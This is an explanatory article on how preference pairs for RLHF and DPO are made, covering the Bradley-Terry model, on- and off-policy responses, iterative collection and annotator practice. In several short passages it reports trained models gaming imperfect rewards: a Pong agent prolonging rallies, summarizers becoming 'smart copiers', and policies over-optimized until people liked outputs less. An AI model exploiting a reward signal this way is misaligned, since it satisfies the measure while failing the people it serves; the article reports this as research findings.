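# How preference pairs are made for training language models with human and AI feedback

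## What a preference pair is and what it is for

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In its first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. After this stage, the model is good at continuing documents but poor at answering people. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert gives such a model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar.

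Developers therefore train the model further, and preference pairs are one of the main kinds of data they use. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred (often labeled "chosen" in published datasets) and the other as rejected. Training on many such pairs makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones and less likely to produce ones like the rejected ones.

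A complete pair can be very short. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" One response, from the model Flan-T5-XXL, is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other, from GPT-4, begins "As of my last update, Cyril Ramaphosa is the President of South Africa" and then advises the reader to check a recent source because political positions change. The label marks GPT-4's response as preferred.

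That label is a single bit of information, so it doesn't show why one response was preferred. The rejected response is out of date, because Zuma left office in 2018. It is also much shorter than the preferred one and doesn't warn that its information may be old. Any of these differences could explain the preference. A model trained on this pair alone could become wordier as easily as more accurate. Separating accuracy from length takes many pairs, including some where the short answer is the right one.

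### Why people compare responses instead of writing a formula

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a number, called a reward, for how well it did. Training then makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most things people want from a machine have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Somebody would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple definition will often reward behavior that meets it but ruins the egg.

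Text has the same problem. ROUGE, a standard formula for the quality of a summary, counts the overlap in wording with a summary that a person wrote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured how often the summary with the higher ROUGE score, out of two, was the one their annotators preferred. The figure was about 57% for summaries from ordinary models. It fell to about 50%, the level of chance, for summaries from their better model, which was trained on human comparisons, so ROUGE was least reliable on the output of good models, where developers would need it most. They also used ROUGE to select the best summary from larger and larger batches of samples. Quality, as people judged it, peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when a model trained on human comparisons made the selection.

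Developers also train models to imitate ideal answers written by people, but writing these answers is slow and expensive. Most people can tell which of two stories is better, even if they couldn't write either. Liu and colleagues also point out that qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity have no single correct answer to copy.

Researchers ask for comparisons instead of grades because early researchers tried grades and found them unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons were almost as useful as such numbers in tests on artificial tasks. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons much easier for people to give consistently. Learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from the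 true scores on simulated robots, though neither was consistently better on video games.

Training doesn't need preference judgments when a program can check the answer, as it can for a mathematics problem with a known solution. Developers now do a large and growing part of their training on such problems.

### From prompt to trained model

The language model being trained is called the policy. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response.

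Making preference pairs starts with a collection of prompts. For each prompt, one or more generators (models that write candidate responses) produce two or more responses. The policy is often one of the generators. An annotator (a person) or an AI labeler (a model that stands in for the person) then compares or scores the candidates, and the developer turns these judgments into pairs. One judgment can yield many pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six. The last step is training, which has two main methods.

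The older method uses the pairs to train a second model, called a reward model. This is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a next token. Training adjusts it until preferred responses tend to receive higher numbers than rejected ones. It can then score responses that nobody has looked at, which is useful because reinforcement learning requires far more judgments than people can supply. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of what the program did.

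In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people label responses, developers train a reward model on those labels, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same procedure, except that an AI labels the responses.

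Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer can train the policy on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. It uses no reinforcement learning, and the policy doesn't have to generate new responses during training. DPO is much simpler to run, but it depends even more directly on the pairs.

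Lambert places preference training in the middle of a current model's later training, after instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million examples for instruction tuning, about a million preference pairs, and about ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. Training has since shifted toward checkable problems, but the last stage for DeepSeek R1, the model that made training on such problems famous, still combined checkable rewards with reward models for general preferences.

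### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model has to output scores, but the data contain only wins and losses. Something has to connect the two, and in most work on preference pairs it is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each response a score $r$. The probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

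The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose response A has a score of 3 and response B has a score of 2. The difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so judges should prefer A about 73 times in 100. If both responses have the same score, the difference is 0, $e^{0}$ is 1, and the probability is one half.

| Score of A minus score of B | Probability that a judge prefers A |
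|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 |

Training uses the formula in reverse, to work out the difference in score from judges' preferences. If 75 of 100 judges prefer A, the odds are 3 to 1, and the difference in score is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points is used to estimate who will win.

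The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as scores of 103 and 102. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Pairs therefore contain no information about whether the best response to one prompt is better than the best response to another, or whether either is any good. The zero point is a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that answers written by their annotators averaged zero. DPO uses the same property. Writing a score in terms of the policy's probabilities leaves a term that takes a great deal of computation, but that term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference.

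The other large assumption is that all judges share one quality scale. The formula has a score for each response but no term for the judge. If 73 of 100 annotators always prefer the longer of two answers and the other 27 always prefer the shorter, the formula fits their choices with a score difference of 1. It fits the same difference if all 100 are undecided and each picks the longer answer with probability 0.73. The formula therefore treats lasting disagreement as noise around a common opinion. Liu and colleagues describe real human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next, so the assumption of a shared scale is false to some degree in every dataset.

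A single scale also requires preferences to be transitive. If judges prefer A to B with probability 0.73 and B to C with probability 0.73, each pair's scores differ by 1. The scores of A and C then differ by 2, which gives a predicted probability of 0.88 that judges prefer A to C. The model cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

A smaller flaw is that the predicted probability approaches 1 as the difference grows, whereas people still press the wrong key at some steady rate, however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of all answers were random. With that correction, a difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.71, and the probability never exceeds 0.95. The plain formula is still the usual choice, seemingly because it is, as Lambert says, a useful approximation that often works well.

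### From video clips to text, 2017 to 2020

Researchers had trained programs on human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, mostly on small problems. That year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind brought the idea to modern neural networks, using pairs of video clips rather than text. An annotator watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one in which better things happened. The annotator could also answer "tie" or "can't tell." The average answer took three to five seconds. With 700 answers, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 answers, and the results were more mixed. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, which nobody knew how to write a reward for, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

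The same experiments revealed a problem that persists in the field. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model inaccurately scored the new behavior that training produced. In Pong, this sometimes resulted in a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on without end.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, using a version of GPT-2. They asked annotators to choose the best of four texts, so that reading a long prompt would yield more than one comparison. For style, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, 5,000 of these choices were enough for people to prefer the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 labels, the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences out of the article. They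 learned to do this because the labels rewarded it. The instructions told annotators to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is always accurate. Some annotators apparently used copying as a quick check that a summary was correct.

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team at OpenAI, returned to summaries and put much of their effort into improving the labels. They used pairs, wrote detailed instructions, answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room and kept checking annotators' choices against their own. The resulting dataset holds 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from the team's 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. When the team trained policies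 harder and harder toward high scores from an earlier version of the reward model, the summaries improved at first, but then people liked them less and less while the reward model's predicted preference stayed high. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied nearly the same method to many kinds of instructions, and ChatGPT followed from that work.

### Where the label comes from

In all of this early work the label came from a person, so it matters who that person was. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, and they state that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mainly those contractors and the researchers who instructed them. They do not claim to have captured human values in general.

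An AI labeler can replace the person who compares the responses. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), people still judged which response was more helpful, but a language model judged which was less harmful by answering a multiple-choice question. The steps after labeling were the same as in RLHF. Lee, Phatale and colleagues replaced the human annotators completely in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They gave a general language model written instructions and two numbered responses, then read the probabilities it assigned to answering "1" and "2". A model used this way is a prompted judge, and its output is a soft label, such as 0.6 against 0.4, instead of a plain win for one response. When they trained one model on AI labels and another on human labels, people who compared the two models' summaries had no preference between them.

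The third source is how the responses were made. If a generator attempts a mathematics problem several times, a developer can pair an attempt that reached the correct answer with one that did not, and label the correct one as preferred without anyone reading either. The developer can also take the preferred response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, a method called delta learning. These labels cost almost nothing, but they can be wrong about a particular pair, because a correct answer sometimes rests on bad reasoning and the weaker model sometimes writes the better response.

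## Where the candidate responses come from

The simplest way to get two responses to compare is to run one model twice on the same prompt. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and then draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs usually give different text. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At temperature 1 the model uses its probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift them toward the more likely tokens. For example, a temperature of 0.7 turns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two tokens into about 0.88 and 0.12. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so developers who want several different candidates sample well above 0.

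Candidates can also come from several models, or from versions of the policy saved at different points in training. People write some of them. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, list rewriting and editing by annotators among the common ways to improve pairs. They also describe a variant in which a second model polishes the policy's response and the polished version becomes the preferred response. *CommunityBench* (2026), a test of how well models fit the preferences of different online communities, takes its candidates from Reddit comments.

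### On-policy and off-policy responses

Responses that the policy generates are on-policy, and all others are off-policy. The policy changes with every training step, so strictly speaking, responses from earlier steps are slightly off-policy. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) uses a looser definition that also counts responses from the starting model as on-policy, as do most of the comparisons below. Off-policy pairs take less work because any developer can reuse a published dataset, whereas on-policy pairs need new responses and labels for each new model.

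The argument for paying that cost is that a label changes behavior most when it concerns text the policy is likely to write. Pan and colleagues worked out which policy DPO would produce if it minimized its loss perfectly. For a response $y$ to a given prompt,

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left( \frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the starting model writes $y$, and $\pi_w(y)$ and $\pi_l(y)$ are the probabilities of finding $y$ among the preferred and the rejected responses. $\beta$ sets how closely training keeps the policy to the starting model. If $\beta$ is 1 and a response is three times as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones, training triples its probability relative to that of a response equally common in both groups. This has a large effect if the model used to write the response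 one time in ten, but almost no effect if it wrote it one time in a billion. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the relative probability grows about 59,000-fold, but the one-in-a-billion response still turns up less than once in 10,000 attempts.

If a policy tends to invent references and the other models in the pool don't, pairs written by those models contain no labels against the habit. Including the policy's own responses gives a judge the chance to reject the invented references.

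The argument for off-policy text is that a policy can only be rewarded for what it produces. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, points out that training on the policy's own responses doesn't solve the problem of good behavior that the policy rarely shows. If all its attempts at a problem fail, every pair compares two failures. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO does not raise the probability of a good response that is absent from the data. Their theorem is an idealization, because all responses share the same network, so training on one text also shifts the probability of similar ones. Developers rely on this effect when they hope a few thousand accurate answers will make a model more accurate in general, but the data still have to contain some accurate answers.

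### What the comparisons found

Earlier studies disagreed about which source is better, partly because they changed the training method along with the data. Li and Khashabi changed only the data. They took about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and used either the dataset's responses, which come from a pool of other models, or new samples from the policy at temperature 0.7. In both conditions, they used the same reward model to pick the preferred response and trained the policy with DPO. They scored the results by length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

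The better source depended on the task. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on-policy pairs gave a win rate 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 points higher on coding, while off-policy pairs were ahead by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Over all prompts the two nearly tied, at 27.3% for on-policy and 27.9% for off-policy, and an equal mix with the same total number of pairs reached 29.4%. The mix had a larger lead with a weaker starting model, the imitation-trained version of Tülu 3 8B, where it reached 20.6%, against 15.2% and 14.2%. One plausible reason for the differences between tasks is that a model's own samples often begin with the same words, and this lack of variety matters much more for a story than for a sum with one right answer.

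The state of the policy also matters. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds each, again with UltraFeedback prompts and a single model supplying all the labels. The table gives the models' length-corrected percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Pairs used in training | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
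| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| One round, off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| One round, on-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Two rounds, both off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama-3, the strongest of the three at the start, gained three times as much from its own responses as from other models' in the first round, and scored highest (44.5%) when both rounds used on-policy pairs. Zephyr began much weaker and at first gained less than half as much from its own responses as from other models'. After one round of training on other models' responses, its own worked better. Sun and colleagues conclude that a policy first needs varied examples to learn roughly what the judge prefers, and then high-quality examples close to what it already writes. Phi-2's results fit this account but add little support, because its scores all lie within about two points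 of each other.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, favors on-policy responses more firmly. Training EuroLLM-9B on pairs of its own responses improved it in 10 of 14 settings. Training it on pairs from aya-3B raised its scores by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all. *CroCo* attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. But quality is hard to rule out, because aya-3B is the smaller model and EuroLLM-9B may have had little to learn from its responses.

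In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recommend mixing on-policy and off-policy responses, and they collected four of each for every prompt. Their improved pairs raised the average over several benchmarks by 2.46 points, but that gain also reflects their rules for choosing pairs by the responses' scores, so it doesn't show how much the mixing contributed. Li and Khashabi's test of an equal mix is more direct evidence. Based on that test, a developer who can't test the alternatives is probably safest using some of each.

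### How Tülu 3 mixes the two

*Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's paper on its open recipe, describes such a mixture in full. For most prompts, the team picked four models at random from a pool of open and proprietary models of different sizes and families, and took one response from each. GPT-4o then rated the responses, and the team built the pairs from its ratings. UltraFeedback had sampled responses the same way from an older pool of models.

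For a further set of prompts, one response came from the policy's starting model and the other from a model in the pool. The paper calls these pairs on-policy, although only one response in each pair is. Such a pair can show both a fault in the policy's own output and a better answer. The team made 96,911 off-policy pairs and 19,444 on-policy pairs from the prompts already used in instruction tuning. In a test on a single set of prompts, datasets that included the policy's responses gave a better average result than a dataset written entirely by other models.

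With pairs from other prompt collections added, the final mix held 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion one. (Lambert's textbook puts the figure at about a million, which is well above the paper's own count.)

The team also took the prompts of three published datasets, including UltraFeedback, and replaced the responses and labels with new ones from their own procedure. Models trained on the new versions performed better. Because the labels changed along with the responses, this test can't show how much the newer responses contributed, but another result hints that they helped. The final mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the small model and 3.3 on the large one. The team guesses that the large model, with 70 billion parameters, had less to learn from UltraFeedback because most of the responses in that dataset came from weaker models.

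### Collecting again as the policy changes

Training on on-policy pairs changes the policy, and after enough training the pairs no longer resemble its responses. The reward model also becomes outdated because, as the review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes, it was trained mostly on the starting model's mediocre responses and scores better ones unreliably. To address both problems, developers repeatedly sample new responses from the updated policy, label them, and retrain. They do this in large batches because updating a language model after each label would cost far too much.

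Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran an early version of this cycle at Anthropic. Paid workers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model, saw two responses at each turn and chose the more helpful one. The responses came from three kinds of generator in succession:

- The first was the starting model, which gave 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness.
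- The second was the same model with a filter. It usually wrote 16 responses, and a reward model trained on the first batch chose which to show. This gave 52,000 comparisons.
- The third was a series of policies trained by RLHF, which the team replaced about once a week for some five weeks. This gave 22,000 comparisons.

The responses in each new batch scored higher on the final reward model and were harder to tell apart. The model agreed with the workers on 74% of held-out pairs from the first batch, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

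To test whether the later batches helped, the team trained two policies on equal amounts of data with identical settings. One used only the first batch, about 44,000 comparisons, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence for collecting comparisons from improved models, but not for weekly updates in particular, since a third of the second policy's data came from the filtered model. Bai and colleagues add that their workers probably improved during the project, which would also favor the later data.

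Having people label every round is slow, so many developers now have a model label the new responses. In iterative DPO, the developer first trains a preference model (a reward model used to choose between responses) on an initial set of pairs. The policy then generates several responses to each new prompt, and the preference model picks the best and the worst. The developer trains the policy on these pairs with DPO, then repeats the cycle with other prompts.

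Iterative DPO usually beats a single round of DPO on the initial pairs, and the usual explanation is that the policy learns from its own text. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found that this explains only part of the gain. They used a small model and a simulated judge so that they knew the true preferences. Ordinary DPO won 63.3% of comparisons on average, and three rounds of iterative DPO won 72.7%. A third policy, trained only on the initial responses but with soft labels from the separate preference model, won 68.0%, so it achieved about half of the improvement without any new text.

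Iterative DPO also took nearly three times as long to train as ordinary DPO. When the researchers flipped 45% of the initial labels, its win rate fell to 11.3%, below ordinary DPO's 37.6%, because a bad preference model then mislabeled pairs in every later round. Few real datasets are that noisy, and iterative DPO was still ahead with 30% of the labels flipped.

### When the candidates are too alike

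When the candidate responses are equally good, a judge's choice between them is close to random and carries little information. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, updated the Tülu 3 procedure for the Allen Institute's next models, using newer generators and a newer judge. Training on the resulting pairs gave a benchmark average of 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old pairs. They suspected that nearly every generator was now so good that the preferred and rejected responses hardly differed. Including responses from weak models in each set of candidates raised the average to 56.3.

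Responses can also differ in wording but all take the same view. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model only writes secular answers, the annotators' choices can't reveal that anyone wanted an answer that draws on faith.

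To find out how common this is, the team at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had prepared to express different values. They used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to individual self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both scales. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers were both secular and self-expressive, a combination that matched only 41% of the people's preferences.

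Drawing more samples doesn't fix this. In sets of four responses sampled at temperature 1, only 15% contained a response with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. Raising the temperature had no consistent effect, because it makes word choice more random without making the opinions more varied. It worked better to have one model write all four responses in a single pass, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Each response is then generated with the earlier ones in context, so it can differ from them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets containing a response with traditional values rose to 60%, and the share containing one with survival values rose to 53%, although neither scale is mentioned in the instruction.

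The difference also affected the results of training. The researchers took prompts from the PRISM dataset and had an AI labeler always prefer the response closer to a chosen value, such as tradition. Models trained on ordinary samples barely moved toward that value, even when the samples came from 21 different models. Models trained on the deliberately varied candidates beat their starting versions in about 70 to 90% of comparisons. The same AI labeler judged these comparisons, so the experiment measures whether models can learn a preference from the candidates, not whether people would be happier with the result.

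The team then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose one of four responses to a prompt that came either from the researchers or from the annotators themselves. In the opening turn, three of the four candidates came from the varied sampling and the fourth was an ordinary response from a Llama model. At least ten people judged the candidates for each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset also shows how much people disagree about the same candidates.

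### Conversations of several turns

Many prompts are the latest message in a longer conversation, so the pair consists of the conversation so far and two possible next replies. In the interface of Bai and colleagues, the reply that the worker chose became part of the conversation, and the worker then wrote the next message. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. Community Alignment used the same scheme for two to four turns. In PRISM, the opening replies came from different models, and all later candidates came from the model that had won the first turn.

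When Anthropic's workers tried to provoke harmful behavior, they picked the more harmful reply each time, and because their choices steered the conversations, the conversations grew steadily worse. The data then contained few examples of a conversation becoming acceptable again. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend that workers choose the better reply instead.

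Ettinger and colleagues made the two conversations in each multi-turn pair for Olmo 3 identical up to the last turn, because whole conversations would be harder to compare than single replies. One conversation might have the better second answer and the other the better fourth, and a single label couldn't show which answer the judge had rewarded. The researchers had no live users, so they extended single prompts from the Tülu 3 data artificially. For 5,000 prompts, a language model played the user and wrote follow-up requests. For another 5,000, they put related questions or paraphrases before the prompt, with answers, as if the user had asked them earlier. They made the two final replies by delta learning, with a stronger and a weaker model.

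It isn't clear how much such pairs add. He and colleagues found that including earlier turns slightly improved scores on the second question of a two-turn benchmark and made no general difference elsewhere.

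## How people compare and score responses

An annotator reads the candidate responses to a prompt and decides which is better. The developer has to choose whom to hire, what instructions to give, what form the judgments take, how to check them, and how to merge several people's judgments into one label. Published projects differ on all of these choices, and the differences can change which response is labeled as preferred.

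### Recruiting and screening

Ouyang and colleagues recruited contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked several responses to the same prompt, and wrote answers to prompts that needed tact. The researchers did the flagging and ranking themselves and looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time on each. They scored the written answers out of 7 and looked for a 6. The team also wanted annotators who covered many cultural groups between them but couldn't legally hire by demographic traits, so it asked candidates for which topics and groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

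For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues screened workers much more lightly. They invited US workers with a "master" qualification on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data, so the researchers read their conversations and kept the workers who wrote sophisticated, varied messages. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not filter anyone by how often their choices matched other people's. When the researchers later compared the workers' choices with their own, they found about 63% agreement, which they call poor.

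Ouyang and colleagues' annotators, who had passed a screening test, agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, hired from the same suppliers without the test, agreed on 77.3%. The test may have helped with sensitive content, its main purpose, but it doesn't seem to be the reason people agreed. The 63% figure measures agreement between workers and researchers, so it isn't directly comparable with these rates.

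According to *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's second generation of open models, Meta tested prospective annotators by comparing their judgments with those of its own staff. In one test, candidates had to agree with the company's criteria on 80% of the answers. In another, they had to match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions.

### Instructions

Bai and colleagues largely let workers use their own sense of what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. They hoped varied data from many conversations would be as useful as a smaller dataset with intensive checks. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but they didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with broken links.

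Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, revised them during the project, and defined what it meant for a response to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When these qualities conflicted, annotators put helpfulness first while labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same pair could therefore get opposite labels at the two stages, for example if the more thorough response contained an invented fact and the other was accurate. For borderline cases in the evaluations, annotators asked themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

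Some questions turned out too vague. The team first asked whether a response was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because annotators had to speculate about how someone might use the text. They replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

Asking about each quality separately can also reduce disagreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a study of training for helpfulness and safety as two distinct goals, compared this method with asking for one overall preference. Annotators who gave an overall preference agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. With separate questions, agreement was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, and annotators also agreed more often with the researchers. Part of the disagreement about the overall preference probably came from people weighing the two qualities differently.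 With separate answers, the developer has to decide how much each quality counts.

Meta collected helpfulness and safety preferences separately for Llama 2. In the safety data, annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of pairs only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta could not have told from the preferences alone that the preferred responses in the last group were unsafe. It left out pairs in which the preferred response was unsafe and the other was safe.

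### A choice between two responses

The simplest format is a choice between two responses. Annotators for Llama 2 wrote a prompt, saw one response from each of two model variants, and had to choose one. Meta preferred this format mainly because it allowed the greatest variety of prompts, since each takes little time to judge. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons. But a choice alone doesn't show whether the chosen response was slightly better or much better.

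A graded preference adds that information for little extra effort, because the annotator has already read both responses. Meta's annotators rated the chosen response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better/unsure". The grades were informative. Meta trained one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness, then tested each on new pairs from the same category. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the reward model picked the same response as the annotator.

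| Annotator's grade | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3 | 80.7 |
| Better | 76.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 65.7 | 60.9 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3 | 54.7 |

On pairs with the weakest grade, the reward models did little better than chance. *Llama 2* gives no agreement rate for the annotators, but reports that they too agreed with each other more often when the responses were more distinct.

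Many developers therefore use the grades to discard pairs. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest grade and treated the rest as equal. For Llama 3, annotators used nearly the same four grades, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better". Developers can also make training depend on the grade. Both uses assume annotators mean roughly the same thing by "better" and "slightly better", which is hard to ensure across large groups.

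### Rankings and separate ratings

Ranking several responses at once saves annotators reading time. Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators up to nine responses at a time. An annotator who ranks nine responses reads each one once and produces 36 pairs. Judging those pairs one at a time would take 72 readings.

The thirty-six pairs contain much less information than thirty-six separate judgments, though. Each response appears in eight of them, so one misread response can produce eight wrong labels. Ouyang and colleagues found that the pairs from one ranking were so closely related that a reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the pairs together, so they processed each ranking as a unit. A ranking also hides inconsistency, because an annotator whose separate choices would have formed a cycle still has to put the responses in a consistent order.

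In a third format, annotators rate each response by itself. Ouyang and colleagues used a 1-to-7 scale for overall quality when they evaluated their models. Ratings can show that both responses are bad, which a comparison can't, and a developer can use them to compare responses that nobody has seen side by side. But ratings are coarse, so two responses with the same rating are often not equally good.

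Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) measured how well ratings capture direct preferences in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, part of the company's HelpSteer series of preference datasets. Annotators rated each of two responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then compared the two directly. The gap in helpfulness ratings closely followed the direct preference, with a correlation of 0.90. But when both responses had the same helpfulness rating, the merged preference still favored one of them in 45.5% of cases. In early experiments, the team also converted ratings into preferences and got comparatively poor reward models. The correlation might be lower if different people supplied the ratings and the preferences, because annotators who gave both in the same task had a reason to keep them consistent.

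### Edited responses and written reasons

None of these formats helps much if both responses are mediocre. For some Llama 3 prompts, annotators improved the response they had just chosen, either by rewriting it themselves or by giving the model feedback and having it revise its answer. The edited response was then ranked first, the original choice second and the rejected response last. The edited response can be better than anything the models wrote unaided, and it differs from the original where the annotator saw a fault. But editing takes more time and skill than choosing, and the edited response seems to be ranked first automatically, without a separate comparison to confirm that it is better.

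Developers can also ask annotators to explain their choices, but this raises the cost of each judgment. In pilot tests for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how people compare pieces of code, annotators who gave only a numeric preference judged about 90 pairs an hour, while those who also wrote a rationale judged 6. Annotators earned €14 an hour for numeric preferences alone and about €15 when they also wrote rationales, so a judgment cost roughly €0.16 without a rationale and €2.50 with one.

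Written reasons make it easier to check whether an annotator read the responses carefully, but their value for training is less clear. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one judge model to write out the annotators' reasons before its verdict and another to give only the verdict. The verdict-only model scored higher on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses (90.0 versus 88.1).

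### Checking the answers

Developers can check annotators by comparing their answers with answers the developers trust. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people labeling interview quotes with a language model's help, took four test questions from examples on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly. Meta reviewed the preference data for Llama 3 as it came in and gave annotators specific feedback. As the model improved, Meta also asked for more complex prompts, because easy ones no longer exposed the model's weaknesses.

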